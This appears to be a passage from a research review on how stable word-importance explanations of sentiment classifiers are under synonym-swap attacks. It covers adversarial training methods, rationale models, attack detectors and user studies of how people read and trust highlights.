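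The same paper also tested rephrased user messages. The F1 score for finding the right passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0, but the score for finding the right message fell from 61.9 to 46.9. An explanation's stability can therefore depend on the level of detail. These results are about safety, not sentiment, and the scores measure agreement with annotators, so the highlighted passages could change without affecting the score. A direct test for sentiment would be to ask the model for its reasons before and after a word swap, and to repeat the question on the original text to measure how much the reasons vary without a swap.

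### Why searched and random swaps give such different results

Atmakuri and colleagues could change most explanations with one or two synonyms, while Zhang and colleagues found a new top word in about 3% of cases or fewer. Both results can be right, because a search gets many attempts. Suppose that a single random swap has a 3% chance of changing the top word. A search that tries 15 synonyms for each of nine content words has 135 attempts, even if it replaces only one word in the end. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

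$$1 - 0.97^{135} \approx 0.98$$

About 36 independent attempts would produce the 67% success rate that Atmakuri and colleagues reported for synonyms. Real attempts are not independent, since Burger and colleagues found that some texts are much easier to disturb than others. But the calculation shows that a search can have a high success rate even if any particular synonym carries a low risk. It also fits the finding that most of TextExplanationFooler's effect comes from the choice of synonym.

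The choice of word matters too. When Atmakuri and colleagues deleted the least important word from each sentence, the attack succeeded on only 7% of the sentences. Yin and colleagues start with the most important word instead, and the swaps they find are often poor. One of their published examples turns "some of their best work" into "certain of their best collaborate", which a reviewer rewording the sentence would not write.

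The gap is also wider because Zhang and colleagues counted only changes in which word ranked first, while Atmakuri and colleagues compared the scores of all the words.

The score that Sakib and colleagues used fell by 9% to 23% after random WordNet swaps, in all twelve of their combinations of model, dataset and split. The consistent drop suggests that random synonyms have some effect on explanations, but the score doesn't measure how many individual highlights changed.

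The best evidence on ordinary rewording is therefore still the comparison by Burger and colleagues, which includes a rerun on unchanged text.

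## What happens to the explanation when the swap changes the prediction

Burger and colleagues, like most researchers who test stability, discarded every swap that changed the label. Chen and Ji attacked four networks with TextFooler and PWWS and compared the explanation of each original text with that of its swapped version, whether or not the label had changed.

### The same damage to the labels, different damage to the explanations

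On SST-2, they explained every test sentence with integrated gradients, and a random 1,000 pairs with the slower LIME. These are the results for TextFooler on networks without any defence:

| Network | Accuracy, before → after | Tau, integrated gradients | Tau, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% → 5.1% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| CNN | 84.2% → 2.0% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| BERT | 91.3% → 4.7% | 0.35 | 0.14 |
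| DeBERTa | 94.2% → 5.2% | 0.64 | 0.21 |

(An LSTM reads a text word by word, a CNN looks at short runs of neighbouring words, and DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT.)

TextFooler changed between 94% and 95% of the labels that BERT and DeBERTa had got right, so the prediction changed in nearly all of these text pairs. But under integrated gradients, DeBERTa's explanations moved much less than BERT's. DeBERTa's tau of 0.64 means that 82% of word pairs kept their order, while BERT's 0.35 means that about 68% did. Two unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. A changed label therefore doesn't determine how far the explanation moves.

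The difference between the two networks also appears with PWWS (0.37 for BERT and 0.72 for DeBERTa) and on the longer IMDB reviews. It mostly disappears with LIME, where the taus are 0.14 and 0.21 and the top-five overlap is 0.55 for both networks. Of the four networks, DeBERTa has the most stable explanations under integrated gradients but the second least stable under LIME. Integrated gradients may behave differently on the two networks, or LIME's sampling noise may hide a real difference. Chen and Ji do not report rerunning LIME on unchanged text, which would measure that noise.

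The number of swapped words could also matter, and they don't report it. Suppose the swapped words in a 19-word sentence fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom, while the other words keep their order. Tau is then 0.60 with two swapped words and 0.30 with four. If TextFooler needed about two swaps per sentence to fool DeBERTa and four to fool BERT, that difference alone would produce roughly the taus in the table.

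### The label being explained

Chen and Ji calculate the agreement "on corresponding labels" and average it over all labels. They most likely explain both texts for "positive" and then both for "negative". If so, the taus reflect changes in the model's word contributions and exclude the reversal that occurs when an explanation switches to a new label.

Users normally see an explanation of the predicted label, so they would notice that reversal. With two labels, it would turn a tau of 0.64 into −0.64. Users would therefore see a larger change in the ranking with DeBERTa than with BERT, even though DeBERTa's word contributions changed less.

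### One swap, three versions of a network

The LSTM that labelled both versions of the *Tosca* review positive had already gone through *adversarial training*, in which developers attack a model, add the swapped texts to its training data with the correct labels, and retrain it. Before this training, the LSTM labelled the version with "cure" negative.

Adversarial training therefore corrected the label but not the explanation, whose top word became "is". A study that keeps only swaps with unchanged predictions would have excluded this pair for the first LSTM but included it for the retrained one. The retrained model could then look less stable because it no longer made the error.

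A third version of the LSTM, which Chen and Ji trained with their own method, gave the right label before and after the swap, with consistent highlights. Their method also corrected the CNN's mistake on "a very wicked sign", which ordinary adversarial training had not fixed.

### Training a model to treat synonyms alike

The method is called FLAT, for "feature-level adversarial training". It gives every word in the vocabulary an importance $\phi$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the network gets to see the word during training. In the paper's illustration, a network has learned to rely on "fantastic" but masks out "marvelous", so after a swap it falls back on "movie" and gets the label wrong. FLAT penalizes such a difference in importance:

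$$\min_{\theta, \phi}\ \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{imp}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{imp} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x')}\Big[\sum_{i:\, x_i \neq x'_i} |\phi_{x_i} - \phi_{x'_i}|\Big]$$

The sum covers only the positions where the original text $x$ and the swapped text $x'$ differ. If "fantastic" has an importance of 0.9 and "marvelous" 0.3, the pair adds 0.6 to $\mathcal{L}_{imp}$, and $\gamma$ sets how much that counts. The other term rewards correct labels on both texts:

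$$\mathcal{L}_{pred} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\big[\mathbb{E}_W\, \ell(f_\theta(W \odot x), y) - \beta H(W \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x', y)}\big[\mathbb{E}_{W'}\, \ell(f_\theta(W' \odot x'), y) - \beta H(W' \mid x')\big]$$

Here $W$ is a string of zeros and ones drawn from the importances, $f_\theta$ is the network, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong label. $H$ is the entropy of the masks, which is greatest when every word has an even chance of being kept. Rewarding entropy keeps most importances near 0.5, so only those of words that clearly help or hurt the prediction move towards 1 or 0. After training, the network receives each word's embedding multiplied by its importance.

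This resembles a rationale model with continuous weights, except that each word's weight depends only on that word, so a swap can't change the weights of other words. Swaps often did change them in the continuous-relaxation model of Zheng and colleagues. The network that follows the masks still combines the words, so their integrated-gradients scores can shift.

Chen and Ji attack the newest version of the model and retrain it three to five times. These are the results on SST-2 with TextFooler:

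| Network | Accuracy under attack: undefended / ordinary / FLAT | Tau: undefended / ordinary / FLAT |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.1% / 12.4% / 17.8% | 0.46 / 0.49 / 0.58 |
| CNN | 2.0% / 2.5% / 37.1% | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.70 |
| BERT | 4.7% / 5.6% / 12.4% | 0.35 / 0.33 / 0.44 |
| DeBERTa | 5.2% / 8.0% / 11.6% | 0.64 / 0.60 / 0.70 |

FLAT scores best in every comparison, while ordinary adversarial training made the explanations of BERT and DeBERTa slightly less stable. But TextFooler still changes the predictions of the FLAT version of BERT on most sentences.

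Each figure comes from a single training run, and chance seems to play a part. When Chen and Ji set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to zero for the LSTM, the masks stayed close to 1 and FLAT became almost the same as ordinary adversarial training, yet its accuracy under attack was 8.4%, compared with 12.4% for the ordinary method. More surprisingly, the CNN kept 42.6% accuracy against PWWS when trained on TextFooler's swaps, but only 14.8% when trained on PWWS's own.

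### Did the explanations improve, or only the labels?

Chen and Ji don't report tau separately for changed and unchanged predictions. FLAT reduces the number of changed predictions, so the average tau could rise even if explanations changed just as much within each group. Their rule of counting a synonym as the same word also raises the scores.

Their PWWS results for BERT come close to a controlled comparison. Accuracy under attack was 14.4% with ordinary adversarial training and 14.6% with FLAT, and accuracy on normal text was about equal. The share of changed labels was therefore nearly the same, so fewer changed labels can't explain why tau was higher with FLAT. It was 0.44, compared with 0.37 for ordinary adversarial training, and with LIME it rose from 0.11 to 0.25.

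For TextFooler, the published figures give a rough upper limit on how much of the improvement in tau could come from fewer labels changing. This limit assumes that the averages cover the sentences each model originally got right, and that explanations don't change at all when the prediction stays the same. Fewer changed labels would then raise BERT's tau from 0.35 to 0.41, short of the 0.44 that Chen and Ji measured, and the CNN's from 0.46 to 0.69, almost the whole improvement. But perfectly stable explanations are unlikely, especially since TextFooler keeps swapping words as long as the label stays the same.

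FLAT therefore probably makes explanations more stable, and because these averages include so many pairs whose predicted label changed, part of the added stability must come from those pairs. It is less clear that stability is an improvement there, because an explanation that hardly changes when the label flips may not reflect what caused the flip.

### Tests that reward movement

Manna and Sett expect an explanation to change when the label does, so they give a method a better score the more its explanation changes. They measure this change with the distance Ivankay and colleagues used, but with a version of Kendall's tau that can compare lists of different lengths. The lengths can differ because a model may process "pesky" as two pieces and "dull" as one.

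Applied to Chen and Ji's undefended BERT, the formula would give a distance of about 0.33 for integrated gradients and 0.43 for LIME. LIME would do better because its distance is larger, but random scores would average 0.5 and beat both. Manna and Sett mean the test mainly to reject unfaithful methods, but sampling noise can help an unfaithful method pass, so the distance should be compared with the one from rerunning the method on unchanged text.

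They also avoid gradient-based attacks, because these might bias a comparison with gradient-based explanations. But their word-level attack is a version of TextFooler, so it tends to replace the words that LIME ranks highest, which may introduce another bias.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses a more specific test on misclassified texts. The researcher knows which words the attack substituted, so they can score an explanation of the wrong label by whether it identifies those words. An explanation that changes at random will rarely identify them, so it will usually score poorly.

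A test that expects the explanation to highlight the substituted word can penalize a correct explanation. Suppose an attack replaces "hilarious" with a bland word in a review that also calls the film slow. The label turns negative because the praise is gone, and an explanation that highlights "slow" is correct, even though "slow" was also in the original review. Replacing "hilarious" changed the label, but the new word doesn't have to be the main support for the negative prediction.

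### Spotting swapped texts from their explanations

Attacks can alter explanations enough for importance scores to help detect them. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) uses this approach with some success. It measures how the model's logits (raw output scores) react to each word, then uses a second classifier to decide from these reactions whether someone has manipulated the text. The reactions to the first few words in the list influence the detector most. The paper suggests this is because two or three replacements are enough to fool the model on most sentences.

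*TextShield* (2023) combines several saliency calculations into a single importance score, which it uses to detect attacked sentences and then correct them. It reports better detection than earlier methods. *Alert-ME* (2023) also builds a defence on explanations and tests it against attacks including TextFooler and PWWS. Outside text, *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) describes work that used SHAP values to find manipulated health records and chest X-rays.

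These detectors are indirect evidence that explanations of attacked texts differ from those of ordinary ones. But they examine each text without its original, so they don't measure how much the explanation changed. They may also just be detecting that a text is close to the decision boundary. An attack like TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, which often leaves the text just across the boundary, where removing any of several words would flip it back. An unaltered review with mixed opinions could be similarly close to the boundary.

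### When a rationale picks up an inserted sentence

For rationale models, the best evidence on changed predictions comes from inserted sentences rather than word swaps. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* adds a sentence such as "The tea looks horrible" to a positive beer review. The added sentence isn't about the beer, so the correct label stays the same, and a good selector should leave it out of the rationale.

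The paper compares a BERT classifier that reads the full text with two rationale models, SPECTRA and VIB. VIB scores every word and passes a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones to its classifier. These are the accuracies before and after the attack:

| Model | Beer reviews (appearance) | Hotel reviews (cleanliness) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 93.8% → 59.5% | 99.5% → 79.3% |
| VIB | 93.8% → 88.0% | 94.0% → 59.3% |
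| SPECTRA | 95.4% → 89.7% | 94.5% → 51.3% |

On beer reviews, the selectors protected the classifiers well. On hotel reviews, the rationale models did worse than ordinary BERT, and SPECTRA did barely better than chance.

The difference lies largely in the words of the attack. When the inserted sentence called a car "dirty" or "clean", VIB put the adjective into its rationale 98.5% of the time in hotel reviews. With "old" or "new" it did so half the time. In beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in only 20.5% of cases. The hotel selector had learned to look for words about cleanliness, whatever they described. (Not all of these attacks were unfair to the model. The things they described included a carpet, and a disgusting carpet is a good reason to mark down a hotel for cleanliness.)

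The hotel rationales changed very little by the usual measure, agreement with human highlights. VIB's score went from 23.5 to 22.6, while its accuracy fell by more than a third. On average, it selected 18.4% of the inserted words, or roughly one word from a sentence like "My car is very filthy". VIB selects 15% of a review, or about 22 words out of 150. If "filthy" displaces one of them, the label can flip even though more than 95% of the old rationale remains.

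In such a case a stability score would be high, and a reader could still tell from the one new word what probably went wrong. With hard selection, an inserted sentence can affect the label only by changing the selection, but that change may be as small as one word. Applying the old selection to the attacked review would show whether the label flips without the new selection.

The prediction doesn't always change when the rationale includes the inserted attack sentence. On a fact-checking task, VIB was right 91.1% of the time when its rationale contained the human-marked evidence and left out the inserted sentence. It was still right 73.6% of the time when its rationale contained the inserted sentence but not the evidence. The paper gives no such breakdown for sentiment.

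Training on human highlights didn't help on the tasks that had them. Under attack on the fact-checking task, VIB's accuracy fell by 8.8 points with this training and by 5.2 without it. Training the selector to reject random Wikipedia sentences worked better and almost eliminated VIB's loss of accuracy on that task. The researchers didn't try this on reviews.

### The same rationale beside the opposite label

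*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2022) opens with an example in which a small, meaning-preserving edit to a film review changes a BERT classifier's label from positive to negative but leaves the rationale unchanged. A user relying on the rationale to check the labels would see the same evidence for opposite conclusions.

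Hard selection doesn't rule this out here because the classifier reads the whole review. The same is true of AT-BMC, the model that Li and colleagues propose. A shared network first predicts the label from the full text, and a second component then marks a rationale, using both the text and the predicted label. Training maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(e_j \mid \hat{y}_j, x_j)$$

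where $y$ is the correct label, $\hat{y}$ the predicted one and $e$ a human highlight, which only $m$ of the $n$ texts have. Because the rationale depends on the predicted label, a flipped label can change the highlight directly, even if the words of the review give no other reason for it to change.

To make AT-BMC more robust, Li and colleagues change names, places and numbers outside the human-highlighted text and add small perturbations to the word embeddings. They also add a penalty that helps the model match the start of each highlighted phrase with its end. They report that PWWS attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time against ordinary BERT and 26.9% of the time against AT-BMC.

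The 26.9% success rate probably understates how often the attack worked against AT-BMC. The test used 100 reviews, and AT-BMC still labelled 38 of them correctly under attack. A rate of 26.9% fits 14 successes in 52 attacks, but a model with 94% accuracy should have labelled about 94 reviews correctly before the attack. If it did, the success rate was about 60%. That is still a large improvement over ordinary BERT, which labelled only 3 of 100 reviews correctly under attack.

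Li and colleagues conclude that robust models give better rationales. Their evidence is that adversarial training raised agreement with human highlights, a measure of plausibility, from 47.7 to 50.6. They did not test whether rationales stay the same under small changes, so it's unclear how often AT-BMC would repeat the failure in their opening example.

### How often do swaps still change the label?

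Synonym swaps can still easily change the predictions of small networks without defences. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, attacked a CNN and an LSTM variant on 1,000 IMDB reviews that each model had labelled correctly. Three synonym attacks, including PWWS, left 0.2% to 2.6% of the labels unchanged. With their new defence, 80.3% to 92.4% of the labels stayed the same.

Those percentages exclude reviews that the defended model misclassifies before any attack. The defence lowered the CNN's accuracy on normal reviews from 89.7% to 79.4%. Of the reviews it classified correctly, 80.3% stayed correct under PWWS, so it got about 64% of all reviews right under attack, compared with 69% for an older defence in the same table. For the LSTM variant, the same calculation gives 76% for the new method and 69% for the older one.

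The defence could also affect explanations, though Bouri and colleagues didn't test this. They limit how far the output $F$ can move when the embeddings of a text change by $\delta$:

$$|F(x + \delta) - F(x)| \le \sum_j M_j |\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{jk} |\delta_j| |\delta_k|$$

$M_j$ is an upper limit on the gradient for each number in the embeddings, and $T_{jk}$ limits how quickly the gradients can change, so the gradient at position $j$ can shift by at most $\sum_k T_{jk} |\delta_k|$. Training makes both $M$ and $T$ small. Since vanilla gradient explanations are built from these gradients, a small $T$ should steady them along with the predictions. But if $M$ shrinks too, all the scores may become smaller and closer together, so even slight shifts can change how the words rank.

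For large language models, how often a swap changes the prediction depends heavily on the system and the attack. Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, asked ChatGPT to label reviews as positive, negative or neutral, and used the method from PWWS to replace words one at a time. The attacks succeeded on 36% of Amazon product reviews and 52% of sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In one case, changing "a fabric of complex ideas" to "a cloth of complex ideas" changed the label from positive to neutral.

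The 52% figure is uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues describe a test set of 1,101 sentences, but every accuracy they report for it corresponds to a whole number out of 31, and 52% is 13 out of 25. With so few sentences, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about a third and 70%. They also found that ChatGPT's answers could differ between identical requests, so some labels may have changed even without the synonym swap.

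Those experiments tested a system from 2023, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current models. In the more recent study by Zhang and colleagues, a small Qwen model nearly always kept its label, but the alterations were random. An attacker who searches for the synonym most likely to change the label would probably change more of them.

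## How people judge the explanations

Most users see one review with one highlight, whereas a program that searches for damaging synonyms can query a model thousands of times. Researchers have asked people like these users whether the highlight looks right, whether they can predict what the model will do, and whether they trust it. People who do well on one of these questions may do badly on another. Few of these studies involve word swaps.

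### Recognising a selector's choice

Zheng and colleagues tested whether people could learn how a rationale model picks its words. The participants, graduate students who knew machine learning, first studied ten real examples. Each example showed a sentence and a version with words substituted, such as "Escapism in its purest form" and "Escapism in its purest kind", along with the words the model had selected in both.

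The students then answered 20 questions. Each showed a new pair of sentences twice, once with the model's real selections and once with mismatched ones, and the students had to decide which were real. Together they got 45 of 80 answers right, or 56%. If everyone answered all 20 questions, there were only four students.

The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

$$0.5625 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5625 \times 0.4375}{80}} \approx 0.45 \text{ to } 0.67$$

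The result is therefore consistent with pure guessing, but also with students being able to identify the real selections two times out of three. The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 80 answers were independent, although they came from so few people.

A study of this size would also fail to detect a modest skill more than half the time. If students' true accuracy were 60%, they would have about a 37% chance of getting 50 or more answers correct, roughly the score needed to rule out guessing.

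Some students said they had looked for grammatical errors and unusual words, and reported "lots of guessing". Zheng and colleagues conclude that people don't understand the selector even after a minimal change, and that completely new sentences would be harder still. The first conclusion is plausible, but the sample is too small and specialised to establish it. The second doesn't follow, because the difficulty depends on how much the real and mismatched selections differ. Two selections that differ by one word could be hard to tell apart even for someone who understood the selector fairly well.

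The study also lacks a comparison group that saw only original sentences. Without one, readers can't tell from the score whether the swaps made the selector harder to understand or the students would have struggled anyway. The prediction probably stayed the same within every sentence pair, as in the rest of the paper's analysis of rationales, but the description of the user study doesn't include this detail.

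### Does the highlight look right?

Asking people to rate or compare highlights is much easier. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained two networks on 1,800 film reviews. Both networks gave each sentence a weight. One learned its weights from sentences people had marked as reasons for the label, while the other learned them from the labels alone.

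Crowdworkers then saw 166 new reviews that both networks had labelled correctly. They compared two copies of each review, each with one network's top three sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. At least two reliable workers had to agree on each verdict.

People preferred the highlights from the network trained on human rationales for 43.47% of the reviews and those from the network trained without them for 20.48%. They judged the two equal for the remaining 36.14%. The network trained without human rationales still did much better than a random choice of three sentences, winning 57.23% of those comparisons and losing 15.66%.

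Training on human rationales therefore made the highlights more plausible. But a high rating can't show that an explanation is faithful, because a rater sees only the review, the label and the highlight. Two models that produce the same label and highlight must get the same rating, even if they reached the label in different ways. The selector that lets a hidden classifier decide and then picks three matching sentiment words would get very high ratings.

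A rating from someone who has seen only one explanation can't show that the explanation is stable, because stability is a relation between two explanations. Suppose a positive review calls a film both clever and funny. The explanation highlights "clever" before a word substitution and "funny" after it, and raters give each version 6 out of 7. The average rating stays the same even though the explanation now highlights a different word.

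Having people rate the explanations for both versions of a review would reveal some changes, such as the one from "treat" to "is" in the review of *Tosca*, but it would miss any change from one plausible word to another.

The results of Strout and colleagues suggest that such changes would be easy to miss. Their two networks had the same three top sentences in only 1.2% of the test reviews and shared none in 33.5%. Yet workers judged the highlights equal for more than a third of the reviews. (Some of these may have been equally bad, since the workers had only one option for both kinds of tie.)

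Plausible highlights can also make errors look more convincing. When both networks predicted the wrong label, the one trained on human rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported that label, while the other network more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct one, which might have made a reader suspicious. Strout and colleagues had too few such cases to draw a conclusion, but they ask whether an explanation should give the best support for a decision or raise doubts about it.

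### Predicting the label after a swap

People who understand a model should be able to predict its answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 trained undergraduates, using short film reviews and a sentiment classifier that was 80.9% accurate. In one test, the students saw a review, its correct label, the model's label and an altered version of the review. They predicted the model's label for the altered version, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the *original* prediction.

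A program made the altered versions by replacing some words with others that had similar embeddings. Many of the replacements were poor synonyms, as when "rich with human events" became "vibrant with devoid events". The altered review kept the model's original label half the time, so this is one of the few user studies that includes both changed and unchanged predictions. Hase and Bansal don't report the accuracy for each group separately.

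In their other test, the students studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's labels for new reviews. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the labels for the new reviews again.

The explanations came from LIME and three other methods. *Anchor* lists words that make the same prediction very likely whenever they are present. The *prototype* method shows the most similar review from a stored set, and the *decision boundary* method shows a series of word changes that flips the label. Some students saw a combination of all four. The table covers both tests on film reviews, with 95% intervals for the change in accuracy:

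| Explanation | Average rating (1 to 7) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Combination | 4.47 | +3.8 ± 11.1 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |

Students were right about 63% of the time before they saw any explanations, and no method clearly improved on that. The intervals are so wide that a useful gain of five or even ten points is still possible for most methods.

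When Hase and Bansal pooled film reviews with income records, the prototype method raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). But their two main tables contain 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would reach p < 0.05 even if no explanation helped.

Students rated the explanations on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME received the highest ratings, though it hardly changed how accurately students predicted the model. Across 640 responses about film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. A small association is therefore still possible, but how well students felt they understood the model was a poor guide to whether they could predict it.

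One of their examples shows why a highlight on the original text may be little help in predicting the model's answer after a swap. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but changed its answer when the review became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". After seeing explanations, students predicted the change in only 7 of 13 responses.

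LIME's formula for the original review started from 0.91 in favour of "positive" and gave each of its five listed words a weight below 0.04. Those numbers gave no sign that the label was fragile, and they couldn't include a weight for "devoid" because the word wasn't in the original review. A highlight can describe the original prediction accurately and still leave out what a user needs to know about a replacement word.

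### Editing a review to change the label

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 participants edited hotel reviews themselves to reduce a classifier's confidence and, if possible, flip its label. The classifier labeled reviews "genuine" or "fake" rather than positive or negative. People can tell genuine from fake reviews only about 60% of the time, so participants had few ideas of their own about which words should matter.

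The rules resembled those for a word swap. Participants had to preserve the experience of the hotel that the review described, but they could change irrelevant details, for instance by replacing "My husband and I" with "We". After every two practice reviews with highlights, they edited a test review without highlights. They could see the model's label and confidence change as they typed. These are the results for a BERT classifier:

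| Explanation during practice | Predicted the label correctly | Flipped it in practice | Flipped it in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear model | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights plus cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Participants predicted each review's label before they saw its explanation. None of the explanations significantly improved these predictions. Integrated gradients helped people flip labels while the highlights were on the screen, but the benefit disappeared in the test.

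The two successful explanations in the bottom rows came from a simpler model. Arora and colleagues trained a linear classifier to imitate BERT, and it matched BERT's labels on 88.2% of new reviews. They highlighted words according to the classifier's fixed word weights, and one group also saw the 20 strongest words for each label. Only that group flipped significantly more labels in the test than the group without explanations.

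Fixed weights may have made it easier to apply the lessons to new reviews, which is what Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted from an explanation. But the best-performing group also received a general list of useful words, and the list alone could account for its advantage. The explanation was also unfaithful in one sense, because it described a different model from the one that made the predictions.

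Participants followed the highlights even when they weren't very helpful. With LIME, 67.2% of people's first word replacements were among the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with 50.8% for integrated gradients. Yet edits to LIME's highlighted words contributed less to reducing BERT's confidence. Developers who measured only how closely people followed the highlights would have preferred LIME.

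### Colours can mislead

Readers may interpret even an accurate highlight differently than its designer intended. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word shaded in red. Darker shades marked words that were more important to a sentiment model. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was *to the model*, on a scale from 1 to 7.

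The researchers had in fact assigned the shades at random, so a word's shade did not depend on its meaning. In a statistical model of about 7,400 ratings, shade had by far the largest influence, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and fell in longer sentences. People rated words with strong positive or negative sentiment as more important than neutral words of the same shade.

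Some participants mixed the model's reasons with their own. One rated a full stop only 3 out of 7, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why it would matter.

These biases affect what a user notices after a word swap. If "amusing" replaces "funny" with exactly the same score, it may still look more important because it is longer. When the top word changes from "treat" to "is", readers may underestimate how much the model now relies on "is", because it is short and neutral. In both cases, people would perceive a different change from the one that Kendall's tau or top-k overlap measures. These effects are inferred, since Schuff and colleagues didn't show participants pairs of sentences.

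They repeated the experiment in German with a supposed fact-checking model, and then in English with real integrated-gradients scores from a sentiment classifier. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. A word's sentiment had a significant effect only in the first, so the prediction about "is" depends mainly on the word's length. Showing the scores as bars instead of coloured backgrounds removed the influence of word length.

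People also judged each word's shade relative to the rest of the sentence, so when a swap makes one word paler, the others can seem more important even though their scores haven't changed.

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed 100 participants sentences from Wikipedia and found that a word's neighbours also affect how important people think it is. In one experiment with random scores, a word's rating moved towards the score of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, like "New York". Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a high-scoring neighbour made a word seem less important.

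The direction of the influence differed when the scores came from SHAP, where the neighbour on the right had this kind of effect within phrases. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as proof that such distortions exist and don't claim that they look the same in every setting. In the phrase "a very bad sign", replacing "bad" could therefore change how readers interpret the highlight on "sign", even if the score of "sign" stays the same.

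### Trust in wrong answers

Trust is a separate matter from prediction, because people can trust a model that they can't predict. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied how much people trust wrong answers that come with persuasive explanations. Their 205 participants each saw 40 multiple-choice questions from fields such as medicine, law and mathematics, each with an AI system's answer and a written explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and stated what they had mainly relied on.

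Fan and colleagues had a language model write the explanations to specification. For the wrong answers, they varied the kind of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the presentation, and removed the explanations that another language model rated least trustworthy. The experiment manipulates the wording of explanations but doesn't swap words in the model's input text, so it has no changed or unchanged pairs.

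| Average trust | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 4.75 | 4.38 |
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Participant relied on prior knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the second row, where trust was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Participants said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. But this row leaves out many cases in which people used their own knowledge and could notice a mistake. Across all questions combined, wrong answers lowered trust somewhat, and on easy questions they lowered it a lot.

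Still, the average trust rating for wrong answers was 4.38, above the middle of the scale. On biology and health questions, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones (5.10 against 4.76). In mathematics and logic, trust was lower for wrong answers (3.95) than for right ones (4.98), perhaps because participants could check the reasoning.

Participants still placed substantial trust in wrong answers, but the experiment can't show how much of that trust the explanations created, because no group saw the answers without them. A participant who knew nothing about a medical question might have given the same score to the answer alone.

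People's trust in an explanation can also differ from their success in using it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares several kinds of explanation and finds that people performed about equally well with two of them but accepted fewer wrong answers with one of the two, a difference that measuring accuracy alone would not have shown.

Fan and colleagues found that trust in the next answer averaged 4.1 after a participant had detected one misleading explanation and about 2.0 after ten in a row. But they counted any trust score from 1 to 3 as a detection, so a participant who gave low scores to everything would produce long runs of "detections" followed by more low scores. The decline may therefore partly reflect differences between people, and it does not establish that users would lose trust if they saw a highlight move after a harmless word swap.

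### What happens when users see both versions

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how users react to seeing an explanation change between two nearly identical texts. *Understanding on the Edge* (2026) is close, but it covers explanations of software behaviour at a boundary, where similar inputs lead to different results. Participants found the explanations useful when they filled gaps in their understanding. One explanation with invented content led to markedly lower ratings, which suggests that a visible error can damage trust but doesn't show how people respond when an explanation merely changes.

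The older studies by Zheng and colleagues and Arora and colleagues showed people explanations that changed. People editing hotel reviews saw the highlights update as they typed. But neither study measured whether a changed highlight made people trust the model less, or whether people could tell a changed model from an unreliable explanation method.

A direct experiment would show participants both versions of a review and compare their reactions to the four possible outcomes. It would also need highlights whose faithfulness the researchers could check, such as those from a linear classifier with known word scores. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether participants who lost trust after a change had spotted a bad explanation or had rejected an accurate report of what the model did.
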